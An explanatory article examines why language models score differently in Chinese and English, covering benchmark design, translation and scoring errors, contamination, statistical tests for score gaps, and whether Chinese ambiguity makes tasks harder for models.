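The team suggested that the models were trained mainly on English text, that the Chinese problems were harder, especially in physics and chemistry, and that the models struggled to recognise Chinese characters in images. Any of these could produce GPT-4o's 9.6-point gap, but the scores do not show how much each contributed.

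Harder problems probably don't explain the whole gap. Models also scored higher in English when Xu and colleagues used the same olympiad physics problems in both languages, and when *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) did so for mathematics. But those tests used other problems and mostly newer models, so their gaps cannot simply be subtracted from OlympicArena's.

The comparison between models is more informative. Claude 3 Sonnet was 6.1 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max in English and 4.4 points behind it in Chinese. Harder Chinese problems would lower both models' scores, but would not normally reverse their order. The reversal also does not depend much on the scale, because changing the spacing between points would not change which model scored higher in each language.

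Qwen-VL-Max was therefore relatively better suited to the Chinese part of the test. It may have understood Chinese better, read Chinese images better, or learned more of what Chinese competitions cover. The reversal alone does not show which of these explains the result.

### Office tasks in eight settings

More recently, *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday office work. An agent might have to find a figure in one document, enter it in a spreadsheet and send an email about it. The agent succeeds only if its result passes every check and it leaves all unrelated files unchanged.

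The benchmark has 200 tasks for each of eight settings: American English, British English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. Human contributors wrote some tasks in each setting, and a model generated others from those examples. People who were born and lived in the relevant country then reviewed them. No task has a counterpart in another language.

| Model | American English | British English | Chinese | Gap between American English and Chinese |
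|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% | 56.8% | 38.6% | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 57.4% | 56.9% | 38.8% | 18.6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 56.0% | 55.5% | 43.5% | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.6% | 27.6% | 18.0% | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 6.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.8% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 0.0 |

Chinese was the lowest-scoring of the eight settings for every model except Qwen-3-4B, which scored as well in Chinese as in American English. The paper's introduction omits this exception and describes Chinese as trailing for every model.

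Ranaldi and colleagues did more than most to make the Chinese and English sets comparable, balancing the topics, software, types of check and number of steps in the correct solution. But they warn that the differences "should not be interpreted as isolated causal effects of language". Two tasks that each take three steps can still differ in how confusing the files are or how exact the answer must be.

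The two English settings offer a rough check on this balancing. They use different tasks, but every model's American and British scores are within 2 points of each other, so the method can evidently produce sets of similar difficulty, at least in the same language. Gaps of 12 to 20 points are therefore unlikely to come from ordinary variation between sets, although the Chinese tasks could still be consistently harder.

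An inspection of 400 failed attempts suggests that a large gap could arise without much difficulty in understanding Chinese. Some agents understood the instruction but wrote the answer in another country's format, such as an American date in an Italian document. These errors made up 6.8% of the inspected failures in English and 26.9% in Chinese. If those shares applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro, formatting errors would cause it to fail about 17% of all its Chinese tasks and 3% of its American ones, which would account for roughly 14 points of its 20-point gap. This is only an illustration, because the shares combine several models.

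Qwen-3-32B scored 2.4 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro in American English and 4.9 points above it in Chinese. Qwen-3-4B also trailed Llama-3.1-8B in English but led it in Chinese. The pattern resembles OlympicArena's, but chance could explain either reversal. Each model attempted each of the 200 tasks only once, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

### MMLU beside C-Eval or CMMLU

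Developers often report a model's MMLU score beside its score on C-Eval or CMMLU, two sets of similar multiple-choice questions written in Chinese. All three tests have four options per question and cover similar levels of education, so a reader may take the difference between the scores as a measure of language ability.

However, the subjects do not match. MMLU includes American history and American law, while CMMLU includes Chinese driving rules and Chinese food culture. A model that scores 88% on MMLU and 91% on C-Eval could still understand English better than Chinese, because it may know more of what C-Eval covers, or C-Eval may be easier.

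The scores are more useful when compared with a second model's. If the second model gets 88% on MMLU and 84% on C-Eval, the first model has a relative advantage of 7 points on C-Eval. That advantage could come from better Chinese, more knowledge of China or more practice on Chinese examinations. Someone studying the effect of the language needs to separate these causes, but someone choosing a model to tutor Chinese students may not need to.

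Translating both tests would help to separate the effect of the language a model is tested in from the effect of the language the test was written in. Suppose that a model scores 6 points higher in English than in Chinese on MMLU, but 2 points lower in English on C-Eval. If translation and unfamiliar content lower scores equally in each direction, the model's general advantage in English is the average of the two gaps, 2 points. The remaining 4 points are the advantage of taking each test in its original language.

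*P-MMEval* (2024), a collection of parallel tests in several languages, found that the language a test was first written in can affect the results. Performance was best in English and only moderate in Chinese on tests first written in English, but best in Chinese and second-best in English on tests first written in Chinese. This happened even though the Chinese and English versions of each test had the same questions. A comparison between MMLU and C-Eval is even less controlled, because each test is given only in its source language.

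### Questions that models may have seen before

A model may do well on a test because its training text contained the questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. Comparing two models does not remove this effect, because developers use different training text. If one model had learned from a website of Chinese exam answers and another had not, the first would have a relative advantage in Chinese that might not appear with different questions.

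Exposure can differ between languages even when the questions are the same. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave 28 models 63,167 questions about cause and effect in each language. Their benchmark, CaLM, is close to a parallel test. About 10% of it came from public English datasets, which a language model translated into Chinese before an annotation company revised the translations. The team generated the rest from paired English and Chinese templates.

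Some of the public English questions had been available for years (one dataset dates from 2011), but their Chinese translations were new, so a model could have memorised the English versions without having seen the Chinese ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to the public datasets may vary greatly between models, and they built most of the benchmark themselves to reduce the problem.

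Models did better in English in almost 90% of CaLM's 21 types of causal problem. Most of the questions were new, so earlier exposure to them probably does not explain the whole pattern. The team suggests the cause is the larger amount of English in training data, but the experiment did not vary that data. The 90% figure also does not reflect the size of each lead, so half a point counts the same as 20.

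Chen and colleagues also compared how models did on public and new questions. On the harder types of causal problem, models did better on the public questions, as expected if they had memorised them. On the easiest types, they did slightly better on the new ones. But many of the new questions on the harder types required exact probability calculations, while the public ones did not. The gap on those types could therefore reflect difficulty as well as exposure, just as a gap between different Chinese and English tests could reflect difficulty as well as language.

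### What to match or measure

Researchers who have to use different questions can match the two sets on features that affect difficulty, or measure those features and report them.

| Feature | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake | Match the number of facts or reasoning steps, because Chinese uses fewer characters for the same content |
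| Answer format | A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest gets 62.5% with four options, but about 50% if it has to write the answers itself | Use the same format, number of options and scoring rules |
| Topic | A model may know American law but not Chinese law | Match subjects, and report questions about one country separately |
| Age | Older questions have had more time to enter training text | Match publication dates, or use questions newer than the models |
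| Public exposure | A model may have memorised answers that are easy to find online | Search for the questions online, and compare published questions with new ones of the same difficulty |
| Human accuracy | People may find one set harder for reasons that the other features miss | Give both sets to comparable groups of people |

Matching the first five features makes a large difference in difficulty less likely but does not rule one out. ChartArena's Chinese and English sets contain equal numbers of charts of each type in each visual style, yet the complexity of some types still differs by about half.

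Human accuracy is useful because it measures difficulty directly. Suppose a model scores 80% on an English test and 72% on a Chinese one, while pupils average 70% and 60%. If the two groups of pupils are equally able, the Chinese questions are 10 points harder for people. The model's score is only 8 points lower in Chinese, so it does 2 points better on the Chinese questions than we would expect from their difficulty.

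This calculation needs two equally able groups of people, which are hard to find. Chinese students who train for olympiads are not comparable with an average American class, and two national samples may have studied different subjects. Bilingual people could take both tests, but few are equally strong in both languages. Another problem is that questions that are hard for people may be easy for models, and vice versa. Human scores can therefore reveal a large difference in difficulty between the two datasets, but they cannot make them as comparable as a test and a good translation of it.

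## How much of the gap comes from translation, scoring and chance?

Translation errors can account for most of a gap. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) corrected the questions and scoring of the arithmetic test MGSM, and the average gap across 11 models fell from 5.8 points to 1.4. On tasks for AI agents, translation seems to explain less. Using the same questions in both languages makes the two sets equally difficult only if the translation keeps each question's meaning and the scoring treats both languages alike. Even then, a small gap may be due to chance.

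### Translation errors in MGSM

MGSM's translators were professionals, but some of their mistakes changed the answer. Peter and colleagues give German examples. One translation dropped the "not" from a question about how many girls are *not* in the scouts, and another changed an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon to one that cost "5 times less". The answer key stayed the same, so a model that correctly solved the German question got no credit. Other mistakes did little harm. One translation turned "Tuesday" into "Thursday", but most models inferred the intended day.

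Some English questions were faulty too. In one, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the official answer, 95,200, is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. The original wording gives about 99,077. The team changed 22 of the 250 English questions. Faults like these tend to lower scores in every language, so they mostly add noise rather than create a gap.

To find bad translations, the team looked for questions that most strong models got wrong in a given language. Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated each question and checked that the facts were unchanged, and the team retested the models on the new version. If they still got it wrong, the team repeated the process or reworded an ambiguous English original.

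| Model | English before | Chinese before | Gap before | English after | Chinese after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.4% | 85.6% | 8.8 | 97.2% | 89.6% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4% | 87.6% | 10.8 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 7.2 | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 90.8% | 5.2 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 92.8% | 3.6 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |
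| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 93.2% | 5.6 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 97.6% | 91.2% | 6.4 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.8% | 94.8% | 4.0 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 93.6% | 4.0 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 94.0% | 3.6 | 99.6% | 100.0% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.4% | 92.0% | 4.4 | 97.6% | 98.4% | −0.8 |

GPT-5 got 15 of the 250 Chinese questions wrong before the correction and none after it. Gemma 3 12B still scored 7.6 points lower in Chinese than in English, so translation errors explain little of its gap.

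However, the correction method favours small gaps for strong models, because the team rewrote the questions these models failed until the models solved them. If a Chinese translation was accurate but harder for the models than the English, a clearer rewording would have removed that difficulty along with the real errors. The corrected scores show that strong models can solve nearly all of these problems in Chinese when the wording is clear. A gap could remain on harder problems, since these models now score close to the maximum on this test.

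Translation errors could still affect other tests, including XLGoBench, whose back-translation check never covered Chinese.

### How a program finds the answer

A scoring program has to find the final answer in a model's response. One widely used program for MGSM looks for a word such as "Answer" and takes the last number after it. It deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, so a French answer of 2.000, meaning two thousand, becomes 2. Replacing the program raised GPT-5's French score from 80% to 90% before the team corrected any questions. It did not change any of the 11 models' Chinese scores, probably because Chinese punctuates numbers as English does. The improvement in Chinese therefore came entirely from the corrected questions.

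A different pair of programs did affect the comparison between Chinese and English. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency*, had the small model Gemma 2 9B try each MGSM question ten times and took its most common answer. They published two sets of scores and attribute the difference to the way they extracted the answers:

| Extraction program | English | Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
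| First | 71.6% | 75.2% | −3.6 |
| Second | 88.0% | 80.0% | 8.0 |

The first program evidently rejected many correct answers, far more of them in English than in Chinese. Anyone who saw only its scores might conclude that the model was better at arithmetic in Chinese. Reading a sample of the rejected answers in each language would probably have exposed the problem.

### Why agents fail in Chinese

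*OmnilingualGAIA2* compares English with ten other languages, including Mandarin Chinese. Its agents use apps such as email and a calendar on a simulated phone, and a program called the verifier compares their actions with a correct solution. With three attempts at each task, the gap between English and Chinese was 11.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 14.4 for GPT-5.4 and about 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

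Google's Gemma 4 31B translated the tasks and the contents of the phone, and people checked only part of the translation. Machine translation can need a lot of correction. When GPT-4o translated an instruction-following test into Chinese for the 2024 benchmark *P-MMEval*, professional translators changed 25.5% of the items.

To find out why agents failed, an AI system examined a sample of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 could do in English but failed at least once in another language. It compared each failed attempt with a successful English one, set aside technical breakdowns, and looked for a translation defect, then a verifier fault, then a mistake by the agent. The team weighted the results to represent all such failures:

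| Cause | All ten languages | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Translation defect | 34.5% | 45% |
| Verifier fault | 10.1% | 9% |
| Mistake by the agent | 55.4% | 46% |

If the Chinese shares applied to Claude's gap of 11.3 points, translation and the model would each account for about 5 points and the verifier for 1. But the Chinese figures come from only about 15 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's share runs from 29% to 64%. Linguists agreed with the system on 128 of 140 failures in seven languages, so the classification seems fairly reliable.

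The weighting matters because a bad translation often makes a task impossible, whereas an agent may make a mistake on one attempt and avoid it on the next. When Claude failed every attempt in the other language, translation was to blame 59% of the time. When it succeeded in some attempts, translation was to blame 12% of the time and the agent 75%. Looking only at complete failures would therefore overstate how often translation is to blame.

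One task was to find events whose titles began with "Research". The Chinese version mistranslated "titles" as 职位, which means job titles, so Claude looked for people's positions and found nothing. It failed all three attempts in Chinese and passed all three in English.

Another case is harder to attribute to translation alone. A user asked Claude to delete "my contact from the US" but had two such contacts. In English, the singular "contact" showed that the user meant only one, so Claude asked which to delete. Chinese nouns don't need a plural ending, so the Chinese request could mean one contact or both, and Claude deleted both. The linguists classed this as a translation defect. The ambiguity comes from a real difference between the languages, but a translator could have avoided it with a phrase such as 我的那位美国联系人 ("that US contact of mine").

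The agent's share probably includes some attempts that were not really failures, because the verifier rejects any attempt with the wrong number of actions, even if the final result is correct. For example, if an agent forgets to invite someone to an event, then deletes the event and creates it again correctly, the analysis counts the attempt as the agent's failure.

Claude also made genuine mistakes. In Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, it sometimes searched for a name in one script when the phone stored it in another, even after noticing both forms. Script problems occurred in 88 of 939 tasks across the three languages, though inconsistent data on the phone contributed to 53 of those 88.

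The verifier uses a language model to judge written replies, and this model did not seem to be worse at judging Chinese than English. On 153 recorded attempts, it agreed with human graders equally well in both languages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.971. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement.

Another problem was that up to 20% of Chinese attempts by models with downloadable weights exceeded the test software's limit of about 131,000 tokens. The team scored the affected failures again with a higher limit. Under the original limit, these models would have looked worse at Chinese than they were.

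### The language in which a test began

Models may do better in a test's source language even when the translation has no obvious errors, because the original wording is often more natural and the content may be more familiar. *P-MMEval* found this effect both in tests originally written in English and in tests originally written in Chinese.

The evidence from tests originally written in Chinese is thin, because it comes only from MLogiQA, which has 80 logic questions per language. The tests written in English cover other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, which may explain part of the change. But other languages also changed rank. Japanese rose from near the bottom on the tests written in English to the middle on MLogiQA, while Portuguese fell from near the top to the middle. *P-MMEval* suggests that shared vocabulary makes Chinese questions easier to translate into Japanese. If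 so, a test's source language can also affect comparisons between two translations.

A larger test from Chinese gave a similar result. Peng and Nie (2025), in *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models*, took 1,096 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national examination for counsellors and tested models on the Chinese originals and an English translation. All five models, which are now old, did better in Chinese:

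| Model | English | Chinese | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-3 | 29.9% | 46.5% | −16.6 |
| Gemini | 36.6% | 45.0% | −8.4 |
| GPT-4 | 40.6% | 46.1% | −5.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.5% | 32.9% | −3.4 |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 43.9% | 45.8% | −1.9 |

Peng and Nie suggest that the translation may have introduced errors and that developers trained some models more heavily on Chinese. Poor translation alone is unlikely to explain the results, because GLM-3 scored almost 17 points lower in English than in Chinese, while ERNIE-3.5 scored only 2 points lower on the same questions. The content may also matter, since the examination tests what China expects its counsellors to know.

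Models do not always score higher in a test's source language. Yu and colleagues used Google Translate to put CMATH, a Chinese mathematics test, into English. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 76–79% in Chinese and 50–55% in English, and Gemma 2 9B scored about 4 points higher in Chinese. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 67–71% in Chinese and 85–87% in English. Answer extraction may have affected these scores, as it did in their MGSM experiment. However, almost all the models that Xu and colleagues tested on Chinese physics problems also did better in English, so a model's other advantages in English can outweigh the effect of the source language.

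### Automatic measures of writing

Unlike mathematics problems, debates and essays have no definite answers, so researchers often score them with software that may itself treat languages differently. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* shows how much this can affect the scores.

The study used embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. It measured how similar each argument in a debate was to the closest earlier argument, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and then averaged these values. A higher average suggests more repetition, although a rebuttal can also resemble the argument it answers.

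Across 71 debate topics, average similarity was higher in Chinese than in English by 0.047, 0.053 and 0.047 under three embedding models. Chinese was the only one of five languages to score above English under all three. Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian scored below English under one model and above it under the other two, so whether debates in those languages looked more or less repetitive than English ones depended on the embedding model.

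An embedding model may also rate any two Chinese sentences as more alike than any two English ones, even if they are unrelated. The study therefore tried a calibrated score that adjusts for each language's baseline. This invented example shows how the adjustment can reverse a result:

| | Chinese | English | Chinese − English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the closest earlier argument | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
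| Similarity of unrelated arguments | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Similarity above the baseline | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

After calibration, Chinese debates in the study still looked more repetitive than English ones under two of the three embedding models, BGE-M3 and LaBSE, but less repetitive under the third, multilingual-E5-large. It is therefore plausible that Chinese debates repeat more, but the finding depends partly on how the software represents Chinese. The similarity scores only weakly matched people's judgements of 200 individual pairs of arguments, though the pairs scored as most similar did contain more real repetition.

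### Could the gap be chance?

A different set of questions, or another run of the same model, would give slightly different scores. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions in both languages:

| | Right in Chinese | Wrong in Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 606 | 60 | 666 |
| Wrong in English | 34 | 300 | 334 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The model scores 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese, a gap of 2.6 points. It gets the same result in both languages on 906 questions, which therefore favour neither language. McNemar's test, which *OmnilingualGAIA2* also uses, is based only on the other 94.

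If the model were equally good in both languages, each of those 94 questions would be as likely to favour English as Chinese. The result would be like 94 tosses of a coin, with about 47 on each side. The test measures how far the actual split, 60 to 34, is from an even one:

z = (60 − 34) / √(60 + 34) ≈ 2.7

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. A z above 2.7 or below −2.7 happens by chance less than 1% of the time.

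A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of questions. The average score is 65.3%, so the calculation would be:

z = (0.666 − 0.640) / √(2 × 0.653 × 0.347 / 1,000) ≈ 1.2

If the scores are not paired by question, chance would produce a gap this large about 22% of the time, so the gap no longer looks significant. The unpaired test is less sensitive because it doesn't account for hard questions tending to be hard in both languages. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.7 to 4.5 points with pairing and −1.6 to 6.8 points without it.

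Published totals are often not enough to run McNemar's test. On the original MGSM, GPT-5 made 6 errors in English and 15 in Chinese. If the 6 questions it missed in English were among the 15 it missed in Chinese, z would be 3.0. If the two sets of errors didn't overlap, z would be just under 2.0. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the result for each question.

In their counselling study, Peng and Nie compared the languages with a chi-square test that treats all the answers as independent. Ignoring the fact that each model answered the same questions in both languages usually makes a difference look less certain than it is. The test also counts five models' answers to the same question as separate evidence, which can make the difference look more certain. The average gap is large enough that a better analysis would probably still find it significant. ERNIE-3.5's gap is less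 certain, because it got only 21 more questions right in Chinese. That would be significant only if its results differed between the languages on fewer than 115 of the 1,096 questions, which is unlikely for a model that got more than half the questions wrong.

Statistical significance does not show what caused a gap. GPT-5's 3.6-point gap on the original MGSM was probably too large to be chance, but it disappeared when the team corrected the questions.

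### Finding questions that misbehave in one language

A few faulty questions can create a gap of several points. Test designers look for them by checking for differential item functioning, where a question is harder for one group than for another even among test takers of similar overall ability. In a bilingual test, the two groups are the English and Chinese results.

Suppose that 40 models take both versions of a test. A researcher sorts the results by total score in each language, then looks at one question:

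| Total score | English right | English wrong | Chinese right | Chinese wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75% | 10 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Above 75% | 18 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Models with similar total scores do much worse on this question in Chinese. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the rows into a single odds ratio. For each row, it multiplies the number right in English by the number wrong in Chinese and divides by the 40 results in the row. It adds up these values, then divides by the same sum with "right" and "wrong" exchanged:

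odds ratio = (10 × 16 / 40 + 18 × 11 / 40) / (10 × 4 / 40 + 2 × 9 / 40) ≈ 6.2

A ratio of 1 means the question is equally hard in both languages for models with similar total scores. Here, the odds of a right answer are about six times as high in English, so a bilingual reader should check the question for a mistranslation, unfamiliar content or an ambiguous word.

This method also finds questions that are unusually easy in one language, for example because the translation gives away the answer. Peter and colleagues would have missed many of those, because they looked for questions that models got wrong.

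The method needs results from many models, and it can flag questions by chance. With a 5% threshold, it would wrongly flag about 50 of 1,000 sound questions. The method also cannot detect a fault that affects every question equally. If all the Chinese questions were slightly clumsy, total scores would fall, but no single question would stand out.

Differential item functioning could also help test explanations based on the language itself. If the questions that were unusually hard in Chinese contained more homographs than the rest, and bilingual readers found no problems with the translations, ambiguity would be a more likely cause.

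## Do words with several meanings make Chinese harder for models?

Words with several meanings probably don't make Chinese much harder, at least for strong models reading ordinary text, though nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question. Recent models can nearly always tell which sentence uses a Chinese word in an unusual sense, even when they can't define that sense. The largest reported gap on ambiguity comes from the spoken-dialogue benchmark C3, whose Chinese and English questions differ too much to compare.

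### The case for ambiguity

The sentence 回头我们再算账 can mean "We'll settle the bill later" when said by a friend who has just paid for lunch, or "I'll get even with you later" when said by someone who has just been insulted. The ambiguity comes from 算账, literally "calculate accounts", a word taken from a collection of ambiguous sentences in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A model that picks the wrong meaning will misunderstand the speaker even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

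Chinese grammar may also give a model fewer clues. Another sentence in the collection, 这个门没有锁, can mean "This door has no lock" or "This door isn't locked." English uses "a lock" for the noun and "locked" for the verb, but Chinese uses 锁 for both. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* that Chinese depends more on context than English does, so a sentence with too little context is more likely to have several readings.

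Even slightly more misreadings in Chinese could add up over a long task, which would fit the larger gaps on long puzzles.

However, English has ambiguous words too, sometimes with the same meanings as their Chinese counterparts. For example, "We'll settle accounts later" can also be a threat in English. Ambiguity could explain the gap only if Chinese left models with more of it to resolve than English does, and if models resolved it wrongly often enough to lower their scores.

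### Counting characters and counting words

Chinese looks very ambiguous if we count meanings per character. The character 明 can mean "bright" or "clear", which are related, but also "next", as in 明天 ("tomorrow"). Deng, Allahverdyan and colleagues (2013) argue in *Rank-frequency relation for Chinese characters* that many characters are homographs with widely different meanings, while most English ambiguity is between related senses.

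The researchers knew of no direct count of homographs in the two languages, so they looked at characters with more than one pronunciation, which usually have at least two very different meanings. An English equivalent is "lead", the metal or the verb. At least 14% of modern characters and 25% of traditional ones have several pronunciations, as do 22% of the 5,700 most frequent modern characters. A fairly complete list of such English words contained only 74.

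Judging by dictionary entries, Chinese characters appear to have fewer meanings than English words, with an average of 1.8 to 2 compared with 2.3. The Chinese average is lower partly because 10–14% of characters have only a grammatical function or cannot stand alone. The counts also mix related senses with unrelated meanings.

Neither comparison is fair, because a character is often only part of a word. Deng and colleagues give the example of 火车. On its own, 火 can mean "fire", "anger" or "popular", and 车 can mean "vehicle", "lathe" or the castle in chess, but together they have the much narrower meaning of "train".

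Most characters in ordinary Chinese text are part of longer words, where their neighbours usually rule out most of their other meanings. Deng and colleagues cite figures showing that 54% of the words in modern Chinese text have one character, 42% have two and the rest have three or more. A hundred words therefore contain at least 150 characters, of which only 54 stand alone, so about 64% of characters are inside longer words. Some ambiguity remains because the single-character words include some very common ones with several meanings, such as 花 ("flower" or "to spend").

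Common English words can have just as many meanings as Chinese ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) counted senses in WordNet, a large database of English words, and found 52 for "running" and 28 each for "saw" and "block". Most words in the paper's sample had only one or two senses.

A count of meanings per whole word in both languages would be more useful, but none seems to exist. Such a count would depend heavily on the dictionaries used. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) points out that people disagree about where one sense ends and another begins. WordNet lists harsh criticism as a separate sense of "attack", but another dictionary might treat it as a metaphor. If a Chinese dictionary divided meanings more finely than an English one, Chinese would look more ambiguous even if it weren't.

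### The spoken-dialogue results

The most striking figures in favour of the ambiguity explanation come from *C³* (Ma, Tao and Guo, 2025), which tested ten models that take speech as input and reply in speech. On semantic ambiguity, where a sentence has several meanings because of its words or structure, the models averaged 26.9% accuracy in English and 4.0% in Chinese.

The benchmark has 1,079 items and also covers four other difficulties. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged most of the answers from transcripts, and the team averaged their scores, which correlated closely with human experts' scores.

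| Task | Items, Chinese / English | Chinese | English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sounds, pauses or stress | 37 / 29 | 20.4% | 29.0% | 8.5 |
| Semantic ambiguity | 118 / 51 | 4.0% | 26.9% | 22.9 |
| Noticing that something is omitted | 35 / 51 | 38.7% | 8.6% | −30.1 |
| Supplying what is omitted | 35 / 51 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 5.2 |
| Noticing a pronoun that refers to something | 30 / 270 | 56.4% | 69.6% | 13.2 |
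| Working out what the pronoun refers to | 30 / 270 | 17.0% | 52.2% | 35.2 |
| Repeating an earlier answer after a long conversation | 38 / 34 | about 36% | 55.5% | about 19 |
| All tasks | 323 / 756 | 23.3% | 35.2% | 11.8 |

GPT-4o-Audio-Preview had the highest overall score in English, 55.7%, and scored 29.5% in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni had the highest score in Chinese, 40.1%, and scored 51.9% in English. MooER-Omni did about equally well in both, with 30.0% in Chinese and 29.4% in English.

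Two of the ten models, LLaMA-Omni and Moshi, do not support Chinese, so the team tested them only in English. Both models did badly on semantic ambiguity. Excluding them raises the English average to 30.8% and widens the gap.

A more serious problem is that the 118 Chinese items on semantic ambiguity are not translations of the 51 English ones. In the paper's examples, the instructions differ too. The English instruction says that a sentence "contains ambiguity" and asks how to understand it. The Chinese one says that the user doesn't quite understand a passage and would like a reasonable explanation, without mentioning ambiguity. The English wording gives a model an obvious advantage because it signals that there are two meanings to find.

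The English example is "They exchanged addresses in darkness", where the expected answer gives two meanings for "darkness": without light, or secretly. The Chinese example is a riddle about clothing in the city of Chongqing:

重庆的夏天能穿多少穿多少，重庆的冬天能穿多少穿多少。

The advice for summer and winter is word for word the same, but the expected answer is to wear little in summer and a lot in winter. The word 多少 usually means "how much", but it can also be read as 多 ("how") and 少 ("little"). A model has to notice the pun and use the season to choose a reading for each half. If many of the Chinese items are like this, they are much harder than the English example.

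The low Chinese scores also seem to reflect very hard items or strict marking more than weak Chinese. All eight models, including several from Chinese companies, scored between 1.7% and 6.8%. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview scored 70.6% in English and 5.9% in Chinese. C3 has no scores from Chinese speakers, which would show whether people also find these items difficult.

Even with comparable items, the result would not isolate words with several meanings, because the category also includes unclear pronouns and phrases that could attach to different parts of a sentence, as in "Mr. Smith loves music more than his wife." Ma and colleagues do not give separate scores for words and sentence structure.

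The same researchers used automatic grammar software to check a collection of real conversations, and found ambiguous sentence structure in 41.1% of the English sentences and 15.8% of the Chinese ones. The figures depend on the software, but they suggest that this kind of ambiguity is more common in English, and they do not support the idea that Chinese is simply the more ambiguous language.

The models may also have misheard some of the questions. Ma and colleagues found that 97.9% of the Chinese characters in real conversations sound the same as another character, compared with 7.1% of the English words. This again compares characters with words, but mishearing could still cause errors that don't occur when models read text.

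Differences in format also affect other parts of C3. In the English pronoun task, models choose which of two answers the pronoun refers to, so guessing would score about 50%. In the Chinese task, they have to rewrite the sentence with the pronoun replaced. The English average of 52.2% is 35 points above the Chinese average but barely better than guessing.

Models' higher scores in Chinese for noticing omissions are equally hard to interpret, because every item contains an omission and a model that always answers "yes" would score 100%. When models had to supply the missing words, they did badly in both languages and slightly worse in Chinese.

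### Not knowing a meaning and choosing the wrong one

A model can misunderstand a word because it never learned the relevant meaning, or because it has learned several meanings and applies the wrong one. Only the second is a problem with ambiguity, because the first could happen just as easily with a word that has one meaning.

*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 850 Chinese words that have acquired new meanings. One is 养鱼, literally "to raise fish", which can now mean keeping several romantic prospects at once. The models first had to define each word's new meaning without context. Then they had to pick the odd one out of four sentences containing the word, three with its usual meaning and one with its new meaning.

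| Model | Defined the new meaning | Picked the right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 67.1% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.3% | 83.8% |

The models often could not define the new meaning, but they rarely confused it with the old one in a sentence. Three native speakers who knew internet slang well also struggled with definitions, averaging 83.0% on a sample of the same words.

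Guessing would be right only 25% of the time, but the task may still be easier than understanding the word. If three sentences are about ponds and farms and the fourth is about dating, a model can find the odd one out without knowing what 养鱼 means there. But readers also use such clues to work out unfamiliar meanings, and they usually have more than one sentence of context.

Context helped with definitions too. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all failed to define the same 1,058 of the benchmark's 4,759 expressions. The models could define 37–50% of these after seeing one example sentence for each, and 53–67% after seeing three. Many of the original failures therefore came from missing information that ordinary text might have supplied.

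New expressions that depend on sound pose a different problem. The phrase 石乐志 (shí lè zhì) makes little sense read literally, but it sounds like 失了智 (shī le zhì), "lost one's mind". Native speakers correctly defined 94.0% of a sample of these Chinese puns. On the full set, Kimi-K2.5 correctly defined 70.8% and GPT-5.1 48.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also asked models to recover the original phrase behind each pun. Kimi-K2.5 failed on 27.9% of the puns it had defined correctly. For 石乐志, it gave the right definition but then incorrectly gave 失智 ("dementia") as the original phrase. The model did not reliably connect the written characters with their sounds. This makes Chinese wordplay difficult, but homophones seldom matter in conventionally written exam questions.

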